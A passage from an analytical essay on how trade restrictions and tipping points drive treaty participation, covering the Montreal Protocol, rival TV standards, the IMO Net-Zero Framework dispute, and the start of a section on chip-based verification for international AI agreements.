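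Moving early was also less risky for a tanker owner than for a state joining a two-way trade ban. A ship with segregated tanks could still use every port, including those that did not require them, so the owner risked only the cost of the tanks. A state that joined the ban early lost its trade with outsiders on top of the cost of complying. If the five states in the example could exclude outsiders from their markets without losing anything themselves, joining would be worthwhile when k is greater than F/T. The tipping point would fall from 2.5 to 1 if T = 3, and from 3.5 to 3 if T = 1. A state that joined alone would lose 3 in either case, compared with 15 (if T = 3) or 7 (if T = 1) under the two-way ban.

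The Montreal Protocol probably fell somewhere between these cases. A state that was already giving up CFCs lost little by ending trade in them with outsiders, while an outsider that still depended on them could lose a lot. If a member lost 1 for each outsider and an outsider lost 3 for each member, the tipping point would be 1.75. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how outsiders had fewer places to sell refrigerants as the treaty grew, which may have lowered the tipping point further.

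When a treaty creates the dependence, negotiators do not have to find a technology with a network effect. They need a product that crosses borders and that customs officers can identify, and outsiders must lose more from being cut off from it than they would gain by free riding. But members can also remove the dependence by agreeing to lift the ban. If they had done so before substitutes for CFCs became about as cheap and good as CFCs, a state would again have done better by leaving.

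## What the evidence says about why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

Only about two dozen countries joined the Montreal Protocol at first, according to Inside Climate News. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that it had 163 members by 1997. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade restrictions could explain this growth, but so could the payments to developing countries, the arrival of substitutes for CFCs, or countries' own interest in preventing skin cancer. Most of these changed within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

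### How fast countries ratified

Members have amended the treaty five times to cover more substances, and each country has to ratify each amendment. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, gives the number of members in September 1999. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, a World Bank study, give the average time that countries took to ratify:

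| Agreement | Members in September 1999 | Average years to ratify, developed countries | Average years to ratify, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 170 | 4.67 | 6.93 |
| London Amendment (1990) | 136 | 4.42 | 7.83 |
| Copenhagen Amendment (1992) | 99 | 5.43 | 7.92 |

Developing countries were slow to join the Montreal Protocol, given that they supposedly faced a strong threat of trade restrictions. The treaty took effect in 1989 with members that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled substances. If that was past the tipping point, most outsiders already had a reason to join. Yet the average developing country ratified in 1994, more than a year after members had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members.

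The averages make the threat look weaker than it was, because they count a small island as heavily as India, some of the countries became independent only in the 1990s, and parliaments are slow to ratify treaties. But countries were similarly slow to ratify the London Amendment of 1990. In September 1999, six years after the export ban on the amendment's substances began, at least 34 members of the original treaty had not ratified it. The substances included industrial solvents that many small economies hardly used, so staying out may have done them little harm. By 2012, all countries had ratified the amendments of 1990 and 1992.

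The large developing countries matter more, because they could have built their own CFC industries. India at first refused to join and planned to expand its production and use of CFCs. Inside Climate News reports that India changed its mind in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the switch away from CFCs. China had joined in 1991, and South Korea joined in 1992. All three joined after members had agreed on the payments in 1990 and before the export ban began in 1993. Their timing is consistent with an effect from the trade restrictions, the payments, or both.

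### Whether early members drew in the rest

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, tries to measure how much one country's ratification affected another's, using the dates on which countries ratified. He models the treaty as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to take part, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. In this model, early ratifications speed up later ones if members benefit from each other's membership, but delay them if outsiders benefit instead, as free riders do.

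An example shows why the rising benefit matters. Suppose that, on its own, country A would first gain from joining in year 3 and country B in year 6, and that the gain from joining rises by one unit a year. If A's membership adds two units to B's gain, B joins in year 4. If it lowers B's gain by two units, because B can free ride, B waits until year 8. But B would also join in year 4 if A had no influence and an event that year, such as the arrival of a cheaper substitute, raised every country's gain from joining by two units.

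Two countries that ratify within a year of each other may thus be responding to the same news. Wagner's model partly allows for this. In the model, the benefit of ratifying rises over time, so countries would ratify one after another even if they didn't influence each other. Wagner then estimates whether they ratified faster or more slowly than the rising benefit alone would imply. He applies the same method to Europe's preferential trade agreements and Germany's bilateral investment treaties, and uses simulations to explore what might have caused the influence in each case.

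Barrett and Dannenberg summarize the result for the Montreal Protocol as showing that early adoption by some countries caused others to adopt the treaty, and that the trade restriction was the reason. This is the best statistical support for Barrett's theory, because in an ordinary cooperation dilemma each new member should make the remaining countries more comfortable staying out.

The evidence that countries influenced each other's decisions to join is stronger than the evidence that they did so through trade. Every country faced the same treaty restrictions, so nobody can compare countries that faced a trade ban with countries that did not. New members may also have encouraged others to join by enlarging the market for substitutes, which would have made the substitutes cheaper. If the benefit of joining jumped in 1990, when members agreed on the payments, a model that assumed a smoother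 rise could overstate how much countries influenced each other.

### Countries that gained from acting alone

Some countries restricted CFCs before any treaty existed. The United States banned them as propellants in non-essential spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar measures. Barrett himself calls the initial conditions for protecting the ozone layer "unusually favorable". The damage from ozone depletion was large, every country suffered from it, and replacing the chemicals cost relatively little. A country in that position may gain from cutting its own use whatever other countries do, in which case it does not face a cooperation dilemma.

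This probably explains much of what the United States did, but the early bans covered the uses that were easiest to give up. Replacing CFCs everywhere looked far harder. The OECD quotes an estimate that American companies were selling over $500 million worth of CFCs a year in 1987, and that equipment worth more than $128 billion depended on them. Negotiations on international controls began in 1981, and by March 1985 governments had agreed only to cooperate on research and to take unspecified "appropriate measures".

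American self-interest does not explain why India joined either. A poor country with little money for refrigerators, let alone for expensive CFC substitutes, could let others protect the ozone layer. But the trade restrictions were more effective because some countries were willing to act alone and became the first members.

In the five-state example with valuable trade (T = 3), if two states will join whatever happens, a third loses 3 units by joining them. Once the third has joined, the fourth gains 3 by joining, and the fifth then gains 9. Paying one state slightly more than 3 units would therefore be enough to bring in everyone. The payment could then stop, because with all five as members, even the paid state would lose 9 by leaving. Without the trade ban, the two willing states would have to pay each of the other three slightly more than 3 units for as long as the treaty lasted.

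### Substitutes and the chemical companies

According to the OECD, DuPont announced in October 1986 that large quantities of substitutes for the main CFCs could reach buyers within five years if the incentives were right. DuPont had commercial reasons to welcome controls, since its patents on CFCs had expired, the chemicals no longer earned large profits, and it had already researched replacements. DeSombre writes that American producers also expected strict rules at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. Rabe (2026) adds that the industry was deeply divided, with some firms, including major American ones, securing patents on the next generation of chemicals.

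On this view, countries joined because the companies that might have blocked the treaty decided they could profit from it. But the companies changed their position partly in response to the treaty. Stephen Andersen, who worked on the issue at the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, recalls that industry opposed the agreement until governments signed it and was "flabbergasted" when they did. The companies disclosed almost nothing at a side event on alternatives he organized in Montreal. Soon after the signing, they found they had more alternatives than they had expected.

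Andersen's account is hard to reconcile with DeSombre's, in which DuPont and the main American industry group called for international regulation during the negotiations. Both could be right if the companies wanted some controls but not the deep cuts governments agreed to, or if DuPont was ahead of the rest of the industry. Either way, DuPont's announcement was conditional. Few customers will buy a substitute that costs more than CFCs until governments restrict CFCs, and a company that expects restrictions in only a few countries has less reason to build a large factory.

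Costs then fell faster than industry had predicted. The OECD cites American case studies in which many industries eliminated CFCs sooner and more cheaply than expected. Lower costs would have made membership more attractive everywhere, and may account for some of the ratifications in the 1990s. They can't account for all of them, because the thriving black market in CFCs by the middle of the decade implies that substitutes still cost more in some uses.

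### What the payments did

The payments come from the Multilateral Fund, which the London Amendment created in 1990 and the Copenhagen Amendment made permanent. A committee of 14 states decides which projects to finance. According to DeSombre, the committee was stricter about funding than the agencies running the projects had expected. At its third meeting, it rejected all of the agencies' work programs as confusing and overlapping.

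In Barrett's view, the payments complement the trade restrictions by making the threat of lost trade fair. Without that threat, a country could hold out for more money or leave others to protect the ozone layer.

Evidence from other treaties gives some support to the idea that money attracts members. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa survey the statistical research on why countries ratify environmental treaties in *The Participation Dilemma*. One of the larger studies, covering 220 treaties and 162 countries, found that countries were more likely to ratify treaties that offered developing countries financial or technical help. Another, of 200 treaties, found that tighter obligations reduced participation but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. However, these studies compare very different treaties, and rich countries may offer money mainly where they already expect a treaty to succeed.

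The timetable may have mattered as much as the money. Developing countries had a ten-year grace period, so they did not have to give up CFCs completely until 2010. A country that joined in 1992 could therefore keep its trade and apply for payments immediately, while most of the cost would come years later. *Who will win the ozone game?*, a game-theoretic analysis of the treaty, calls this grace period a cause of instability and argues that developing countries could have bargained for larger payments. DeSombre also thought in 2000 that large developing countries might refuse to phase out the chemicals when required.

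On the whole, developing countries did phase out ozone-depleting substances. Lundberg and colleagues find that these countries on average used less than their limits for most of the period, and often cut their use before they had to. This is some evidence that the payments and the cheaper substitutes changed what countries wanted to do. Fear of losing trade could explain why a country would meet its limits, but not why it would stay well below them.

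Still, the Fund has supported developing countries for decades. In the five-state example, a payment could stop once it had tipped the others. If the negotiators had cared only about reaching the tipping point, they could have paid a few important countries for a few years. The Fund's long life suggests either that the trade threat was too weak by itself to keep every country in the treaty or that, as Barrett argues, the threat would have been unfair without the payments.

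### Evidence from other trade agreements

Countries differ in how much trade they have to lose, so Lundberg and colleagues tested whether those that had signed more regional trade agreements ratified the treaty's later amendments sooner. Each additional trade agreement was associated with a 36 to 45 percent higher chance of ratifying the London Amendment in a given year, and a 14 to 33 percent higher chance for the Copenhagen Amendment.

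Some of the trade agreements also required their members to control ozone-depleting substances or comply with the Montreal Protocol. For the London Amendment, each agreement with such a clause was associated with a further increase of 22 to 30 percent. Lundberg and colleagues estimated each effect with two statistical models, and in one the effect of the clauses could have been due to chance.

These results fit the theory that countries join to protect their trade. But a government that decides to open its economy may sign trade agreements and environmental treaties for the same reason. The second model compares each country with itself over time, which controls for permanent differences between countries but not for changes of government or policy. The results also provide little evidence about the original treaty, because the first trade agreements with ozone clauses took effect in 1994,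 after most of the important countries had joined.

The study also compares each country's reported use of a substance with its limit over the three years before and after the country signed a trade agreement, in 874 episodes. Where the treaty sets a limit only for certain years, the study fills the gaps with a straight line. For example, developing countries could use 15 percent of their baseline amount of CFCs in 2007 and none in 2010, so the study uses limits of 10 percent for 2008 and 5 percent for 2009.

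After signing a trade agreement without an ozone clause, countries moved closer to their CFC limits by an average of about 980 tons, with tons weighted by damage to the ozone layer. They mostly stayed within the limits, because the average country in the sample was 1,402 tons below its target. After signing an agreement with an ozone clause, countries moved further below their limits.

The clauses had much the same effect on CFCs whether or not a country could enforce them through the trade agreement's procedure for settling disputes. This is hard to explain by the threat of lost trade alone. Lundberg and colleagues reply that most countries were already complying, so there was little to punish, and that the Montreal Protocol was already binding. They also suggest that rich trading partners may have passed on technology. However, governments reported the data on ozone-depleting substances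 themselves, so the study could not have detected production they hid or did not know about.

### Smuggling and hidden production

The trade restrictions give governments a reason to join, but it is companies and smugglers who make and sell CFCs illegally. In the 1990s, rich countries were phasing out CFCs while developing countries could still use them, and producers in rich countries could legally make some extra for developing countries. Recycled CFCs did not count towards the limits either, so smugglers could pass off newly made CFCs as recycled.

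The treaty's ban on trade with outsiders could do little about smuggling, which often took place between members. The better other companies complied, the scarcer legal CFCs became and the more a smuggler could charge. Smugglers' incentive was therefore the opposite of the one Barrett describes for governments. DeSombre attributes the black market partly to the domestic measures that states chose to carry out the treaty. She considers it a side effect of the treaty's success and probably not a fatal one. In 1997 members agreed on a licensing system for trade in the chemicals to help customs officers tell legal shipments from illegal ones.

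A more serious breach came to light in 2018, when scientists reported that global emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. All countries were supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) traced much of the rise to eastern China by combining measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how winds carry the gas. The study estimated that the region emitted about 7,000 tons a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase.

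China stepped up its inspections, and later measurements showed that emissions from the region had fallen back to about their earlier level by 2019. The treaty allows members to respond to a breach by offering assistance, issuing a caution, or suspending the offending member's rights, in which case it could lose its funding or its trade in the controlled substances. The other members did not use suspension, the harshest of these responses, against China, and as of 2022 they had never used it against anyone.

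It is hard to say whether the possibility of suspension influenced China. By then the threat had less force for CFCs, because countries had almost no legal CFC trade left to lose. Members could still have restricted trade in newer chemicals, but a ban on a narrow group of goods gets weaker as those goods disappear. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that clauses in broader trade agreements could address this by letting countries retaliate with tariffs on other goods.

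Penalties also work only if others detect the breach. In this case, detection took several years and required a network of stations that could measure the gas in the air. The measurements could show which region the gas came from, but not whether the government had known about its production.

### The Kigali Amendment

The treaty encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are powerful greenhouse gases. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that HFC emissions rose by 0.19 to 0.25 percent for each 1 percent cut in the limit on HCFCs, the chemicals that HFCs replaced. In 2016, members agreed on the Kigali Amendment, under which rich countries must cut their use of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036 and developing countries must make most of their cuts by the mid-2040s.

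The Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019, but its ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified it starts only in 2033. The ban was conditional on at least 70 ratifications, about a third of the treaty's 198 parties. If trade were spread evenly among the parties, 70 would be too few to be the tipping point of a two-way ban, because that point is always above half of the other countries when complying has a net cost.

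Countries ratified the Kigali Amendment much faster than they had ratified the amendments of the 1990s. More than 150 had done so by the end of 2023, about a decade or more before they could have lost any trade in HFCs by staying out. The ban on HFC trade with non-parties, which starts in 2033, may still have influenced them, because a company building a refrigerator factory needs to know where it can sell its products after that date. But it seems at least as important that the Multilateral Fund was already in place, that governments had worked with the treaty for decades, and that many companies had substitutes to sell.

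In the United States, for example, the chemical industry and Republican senators pressed the first Trump administration to join the amendment, but the White House delayed, according to Inside Climate News. President Biden began the ratification process in January 2021, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022. American companies wanted access to the market for next-generation chemicals, and they had begun asking for it long before any trade ban could take effect.

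## Retaliation, failed coordination and rival standards

The Montreal Protocol's trade bans covered a narrow group of goods that members were already giving up, so outsiders had little to gain from retaliating. A treaty that threatened trade in general would give them more reason to retaliate. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus analyzed such a treaty for climate change, a "climate club" whose members adopt a common carbon tax and put tariffs on imports from non-members. As Barrett and Dannenberg point out, he assumes that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate against the club.

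### How retaliation changes the game

Barrett and Dannenberg's model shows how much depends on that assumption. Each pair of countries faces a dilemma over tariffs. A country's payoff from a partner is *a* if it alone charges a tariff, *b* if neither does, *c* if both do and *d* if only the partner does, where *a* > *b* > *c* > *d*. Treaty members contribute to the shared good, trade freely with each other and charge outsiders tariffs.

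Suppose that outsiders do not retaliate and that k other countries have joined. The next country to join escapes the members' tariffs, which is worth b − d for each member. It can also tax imports from the remaining outsiders while they leave its own exports alone, which is worth a − b for each outsider. In return it gives up F, its private gain from not contributing. Joining pays when

(b − d)k + (a − b)(N − 1 − k) > F

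The game can take four forms, depending on whether the trade gain on the left exceeds F for a country that joins alone and for one that joins last:

| Joining alone pays | Joining last pays | Form of the game | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Cooperation dilemma | Nobody |
| Yes | No | Chicken | Some countries |
| No | Yes | Coordination game | Everybody or nobody |
| Yes | Yes | Joining is always best | Everybody |

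A game of chicken arises because a small club can profit by taxing many outsiders. As the club grows, fewer outsiders are left to tax, and at some point the next country would rather free ride than join.

If outsiders retaliate, a member gets c instead of a from each outsider, and an outsider gets c instead of d from each member. Both changes make joining less attractive. A country that joins alone faces a trade war with every other country and always loses, so neither chicken nor the game in which joining is always best can occur. The game is then either a dilemma or the coordination game of a two-way trade ban. In that coordination game, the tipping point is always above half of the other countries, and staying out is the safer choice.

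The five-player game with high gains from trade has b = 3, c = 0 and F = 3. Adding a = 4 and d = −1 as an illustration gives these net gains from joining:

| Number of other countries that have joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders do not retaliate | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Outsiders retaliate | −15 | −9 | −3 | 3 | 9 |

Without retaliation, every country joins regardless of what the others do, so the club can start without diplomacy. Retaliation means that a country joins only after three others have.

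Nordhaus finds that a club may attract all countries, some or none, depending on the carbon tax and the tariff. Barrett and Dannenberg object that because he finds these outcomes with a computer algorithm, it is unclear what kind of game produces them. When every country joins, joining may always have been the best choice, or the algorithm may have happened to settle on the better of two stable outcomes.

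They also argue that a promise not to retaliate is not credible. In the illustration, an outsider gets −1 from each member if it keeps its promise and 0 if it retaliates. The argument is more convincing for large economies than for small ones. A small country's tariff hardly affects the prices its suppliers charge, so it may cost the country's own consumers more than it brings in. But a club that could pressure only small countries into joining would do little for the climate.

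### An experiment with 600 students

Barrett and Dannenberg tested how well people cope with the coordination game that remains. They recruited 600 students at two German universities and put them in groups of five, with 20 groups in each of six versions of the experiment. Players handed in a red card to contribute or a black card to hold back. Each token they earned was worth four euro cents. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods.

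Each group played 25 rounds in five phases. In the first phase, trade stayed free whatever the players did, so they faced only the ordinary cooperation dilemma. Before each of the four later phases, they voted on whether to link the dilemma to trade. If they voted to link them, they played one of the two tariff games described earlier. The tipping point was three other players when the gains from trade were high and four when the gains were low.

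A group that links the two issues does badly if its members then split between contributing and holding back. If two players contribute and three hold back, the group averages 19 tokens each without linkage and 11.8 with it when gains from trade are high. When gains from trade are low, the average is 11 tokens without linkage and 8.6 with it.

In one pair of versions, a single vote was enough to impose linkage on the whole group, and every player could then play either card. In another pair, linkage needed a majority as large as the tipping point, three of the five players or four of the five, and everybody who had voted for it had to contribute for the whole phase. The table shows how many groups played the linked game in the phases after the first and last votes, and how often their members contributed:

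| Gains from trade and voting rule | Linked groups, first vote | Contributions | Linked groups, last vote | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, one vote | 16 of 20 | 85% | 16 of 20 | 94% |
| High, binding majority | 10 of 20 | 98% | 19 of 20 | 99% |
| Low, one vote | 20 of 20 | 58% | 15 of 20 | 72% |
| Low, binding majority | 8 of 20 | 100% | 15 of 20 | 100% |

Under the one-vote rule, 19 groups tried linkage at some point when gains from trade were high, and 15 of them coordinated successfully. When gains were low, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half succeeded. Under the binding majority rule, 19 groups tried linkage when gains were high and 15 when they were low, and nearly all of them did well. Much of this success came from the rule itself, because most players in a linked group had to contribute.

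Linkage can raise contributions without making groups better off. After the first vote in the one-vote version with high gains, linked groups contributed 85 percent of the time and unlinked groups 37 percent, yet both averaged 18.9 tokens. The groups that failed to coordinate lost enough trade to offset the others' gains.

Failure was also hard to reverse. Under the one-vote rule, groups failed to coordinate in 18 phases, and after 15 of these they either failed again or abandoned linkage. Groups that hesitated under the binding majority were still fairly likely to try linkage later. The binding majority gave significantly higher average payoffs than the one-vote rule when gains from trade were low. When gains were high, the average was not significantly higher, because groups that waited had missed some of the benefit. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the binding majority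 in both cases.

Many players under the binding majority voted against linkage, although in theory they could not lose by voting for it. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that these players expected the others to behave the same way in both games. If each of the other four decides by coin toss whether to contribute, a player who holds back in the unlinked game with high gains gets 21 on average. Contributing in the linked game gives 22 if all the others contribute, but only 17 if one does not. In a questionnaire afterwards, players who had never played the linked game reported similar expectations for both games, while those who had played it reported different expectations for each.

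The two remaining versions required the same majority but left everybody free to play either card. They did no better than the one-vote rule, so a vote that only reveals what people want is not enough. The commitment to contribute made most of the difference. For climate change, a non-binding decision by a conference of governments would resemble a vote without that commitment, and a treaty that takes effect at its tipping point would resemble a vote with it.

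The experiment leaves out several difficulties that states face. All players were identical, and none could punish another for voting to link. Those who rejected linkage were sure of free trade, whereas real trade cooperation may break down by itself.

### Whether members would go through with it

In 2008, Barrett questioned whether strong trade restrictions would be credible and legitimate, and his doubts are especially relevant when outsiders can retaliate. In the illustration, each member of a three-country club gains 2 by putting tariffs on the two outsiders if they do not retaliate, and loses 6 if they do. Members who are eager to act in Nordhaus's model would therefore lose heavily by carrying out the same threat once outsiders can respond. They might still do so if they expected the outsiders to give in, but the outsiders might be waiting for the members to give in.

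Legitimacy affects this contest. A government that thinks a treaty requires too much of it will find it easier to justify retaliation at home and to recruit other governments to its side. The World Trade Organization's position on climate tariffs was ambiguous when Barrett and Dannenberg wrote, although its rulings suggested that it would look more favorably on joint action than on one country acting alone. Negotiators considered several ways of dealing with trade measures in an early draft of the Paris Agreement, but the final agreement has no link to trade.

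Members could instead lower the tariffs they charge each other and leave those on outsiders unchanged, which would give outsiders less to complain about. But tariffs were already low in 2019, so Barrett and Dannenberg expected further cuts to give countries much less reason to join than raising tariffs on outsiders would.

### When states disagree about whose standard to use

In the games so far, every state agrees on which outcome is best. States choosing a technical standard may agree that they need a common one but disagree about whose to adopt, because the winner's companies already hold the patents and know how to make the equipment. In the following illustration, country 1 has developed standard X and country 2 has developed standard Y. Country 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

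| | Country 2 uses X | Country 2 uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 uses X | 10, 6 | 3, 3 |
| Country 1 uses Y | 3, 3 | 6, 10 |

Both countries would rather use the other's standard and get 6 than have two incompatible standards and get 3. But each would get 4 more if the other adopted its standard instead, so each has a reason to hold out in the hope that the other gives in. If neither knows what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each insists on its own standard with a probability of 70 percent. They then end up with different standards 58 percent of the time and get 5.1 each on average, less than the 6 either would get by accepting the other's standard at once.

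The political scientist Stephen Krasner applied this kind of game to radio, television and telecommunications in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that the difficulty was often disagreement over which of several cooperative outcomes to choose, rather than free riding, and that power largely determined the choice. A powerful state may decide who takes part in the negotiations, move first so that others have to follow, or use threats and rewards to change what others gain from each choice.

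James Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states have more reason to keep an agreement they expect to last, since they would lose many years of benefits by breaking it. But they also have more to gain by holding out for better terms, because those terms would last too. A standard that is hard to abandon may therefore be easy to enforce but hard to agree on.

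Color television is an example of a lasting split. The United States had adopted its NTSC system in 1953, but European governments wanted a better one and hoped to share it. France promoted its own system, SECAM, while West Germany promoted PAL. The Soviet Union sided with France in 1965, and international meetings in Vienna that year and in Oslo the next failed to produce a single European standard. In 1967, broadcasters in France and the Soviet Union began using SECAM, and those in West Germany and Britain began using PAL. The systems remained in use until digital television replaced them decades later.

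Households and broadcasters had by then bought equipment that would have been expensive to replace. In the illustration, a country that has already installed Y gains only 3 by moving to X, so it will stay with Y if replacing its equipment costs more than that. Converters and television sets that could handle several systems also reduced the disadvantages of having different standards. If they raised the payoff from using different standards from 3 to 5, a country would gain only 1 by adopting the other standard. Tankers could not avoid a port's rules this way, because an ordinary cargo tank cannot be converted into a segregated one when the ship arrives.

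### The Net-Zero Framework

Governments have recently tried to add a new standard to MARPOL, the treaty that required segregated ballast tanks. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), formerly IMCO, wants international shipping to reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by about 2050. In April 2025 it approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would become a new chapter of MARPOL's air pollution rules. IMO (2025) describes the framework's two main elements as a global fuel standard and a price on emissions.

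The standard would limit the greenhouse gases that ships emit per unit of energy, and the limits would tighten over time. They would apply to oceangoing ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 percent of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). Ships that emitted too much would pay into a fund that would reward ships using cleaner fuels and help vulnerable countries. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) puts the expected revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

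The rewards address a problem in Barrett's model of technology switching, where early adopters pay the most. Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) reports that sustainable methanol cost $48.47 per gigajoule in Singapore in October 2026, more than twice as much as conventional marine fuel at $22.78. Low-carbon fuels made up less than 1 percent of the fuel ships used. Few shipowners would switch first at those prices, even if widespread use eventually made the fuels cheaper and easier to find.

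Sixty-three states voted for the framework in April 2025, including the European Union's members, China, India, Japan and Brazil. The United States had walked out of the meeting and warned that it might take "reciprocal measures". In August, Rubio, Lutnick and two other members of the U.S. cabinet called the framework a global carbon tax in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* and said they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if other governments did not support them. They also objected to whose technology the framework would favor, complaining that its fuel standards would benefit China and exclude liquefied natural gas and biofuels, where American industry leads.

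Shortly before the October meeting that was supposed to adopt the framework, the United States listed the measures it was considering against states that supported adoption. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*, these included sanctions, visa restrictions, port fees and limits on access to American ports. President Trump attacked the plan on social media the day before the expected vote.

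gCaptain's *IMO Delays Adoption of Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* says that Singapore proposed delaying the framework and Saudi Arabia called for a vote on the delay. Governments agreed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year without voting on whether to adopt it. Reccessary's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* reports that China, India and Kenya, which had backed the framework in April, supported the delay, while Greece and Cyprus abstained. At least 14 of the 63 states that had voted for the framework in April did not vote against the delay.

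Supporters had another reason to avoid a narrow victory. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025), states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn such a vote by objecting in writing afterwards. Liberia and Panama are two of the largest ship registries. S&P Global reported that Liberia opposed the framework, and that Panama voted for it in April but later backed the delay.

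Delegates also argued over how states should consent to the framework. The proposed procedure would bind every party that did not object. Bureau Veritas, a classification society, reports that some delegations wanted each state to accept the framework explicitly, as with a new treaty. Explicit acceptance would have delayed the framework and shown the United States which governments to punish.

### A second year of negotiations

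Nobody had settled the matter by the time the year was up. In April 2026, governments agreed to accept further amendments and to hold two more rounds of technical talks, as Cyprus Mail's *IMO emissions deal slips towards 2027 as Cyprus shipowners are left waiting* (2026) recounts. At the round in September, 38 of the countries that spoke wanted to keep the carbon price and the fund, and 17 opposed them. But many governments had plans of their own:

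| Government | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Liberia | Limits that depend on whether clean fuels are available and affordable, and tradable credits instead of most of the fund |
| Brazil | Easier targets at the start |
| Tuvalu | Tougher requirements |
| China | More credit for wind propulsion, solar power and electricity from shore |
| Japan and several Middle Eastern states | A right for shipowners to pay for clean shipping projects directly |

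Most of these governments wanted some common rule, so their quarrel resembles the one over color television more than an ordinary cooperation dilemma. Reopening the text gave each government another chance to change it in its own favor. When the November talks ended, a majority of the states that spoke still supported the original design, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), but the governments could not agree on a text. Japan and Singapore had led informal talks and produced a summary, but some governments objected even to recognizing it formally.

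IMO then used December 4, the day it had reserved for adopting the framework, for more negotiations. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) adds that several delegations now argued that mandatory payments did not belong in MARPOL's air pollution rules. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reported on December 3 that governments were about to postpone adoption again and reopen both the fuel targets and the pricing system. The rules would then take effect in 2029 instead of 2027. The original version was still formally an option, but its adoption looked increasingly unlikely.

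The price on emissions attracted more opposition than the fuel standard. This fits Barrett's view that standards are easier to agree on than carbon taxes, since a standard does not require governments to decide who collects billions of dollars a year and who receives them. But without the fund, there would be less money to help the first ships pay for expensive fuel, so although a standard alone might be easier to adopt, ships might find it harder to meet.

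### Tipping when a powerful state threatens adopters

In 1978, the United States used access to its ports to push other governments towards the tanker standard, but in 2025 it threatened to restrict that access for countries that supported a new standard. A state that controls access to a large market can use that access to push other states towards a common rule or away from it.

The five-player game with high gains from trade shows how such a threat works. If all five states can join, the last to join gains 9. If one state refuses whatever happens, only four can join, and the last of those gains just 3. If the refusing state also imposes a penalty of more than 3 on each state that joins, none of the four will want to join, however many others have, and the coordination game becomes a dilemma again.

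The threat is weaker if the refusing state can do only limited harm. Suppose it can inflict 8 units in total, spread equally over the states that join. If four states join, each loses 2, and the last to join still comes out 1 ahead. But a state that joined alone would bear all 8 on top of the 15 it would lose anyway. A large group might withstand the United States, especially since punishing many trading partners would be expensive for the Americans too. Each government still had to decide whether to oppose the delay before it knew how large the group would be.

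An entry-into-force clause does not solve this problem, because a government that wants to stop the treaty can punish states for supporting it long before it takes effect. In the laboratory, players could safely vote for linkage because no other player could penalize them for it.

It is uncertain how much of the outcome was due to American threats. Many delegates blamed them, but Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the framework, and some governments worried about its effect on transport costs. China's later proposals suggest that it also wanted different terms. Governments did not stay united long enough in October 2025 to impose any requirements on shipowners, so the vote did not test whether owners would switch fuels once enough others had.

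The United States kept up the pressure after the delay. E&E News' *Trump delayed a global carbon tax* describes a State Department cable saying that Washington would not tolerate a fund that spent carbon revenue on cutting the industry's emissions. By late November 2026, Ship & Bunker was citing reports that the United States might accept a deal starting in 2029 without a carbon tax.

Shipping companies have warned that, without a global agreement, they will face a patchwork of national and regional rules. Such rules could still spread as double hulls did, starting with one large importer. That importer would have to withstand American retaliation, which is easier for an economy the size of the European Union than for Kenya.

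## What a chip or data-center standard for AI would contain

MARPOL's equipment rules worked better than its discharge limits partly because an inspector could check a tanker's tanks in port instead of having to catch the ship discharging oil at sea. Proposals for international agreements on AI focus on computer chips for a similar reason. Training the most capable ("frontier") AI models takes many thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. A government can't easily find a new algorithm or a copied file in another country, but it can look for the chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) adds that sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, and that the number of calculations used in training is a rough measure of what a model can do.

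Only a few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a small number of factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip before it reached a buyer.

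Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organization Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. In separate work covering only large facilities, Epoch AI identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips.

### Compute thresholds

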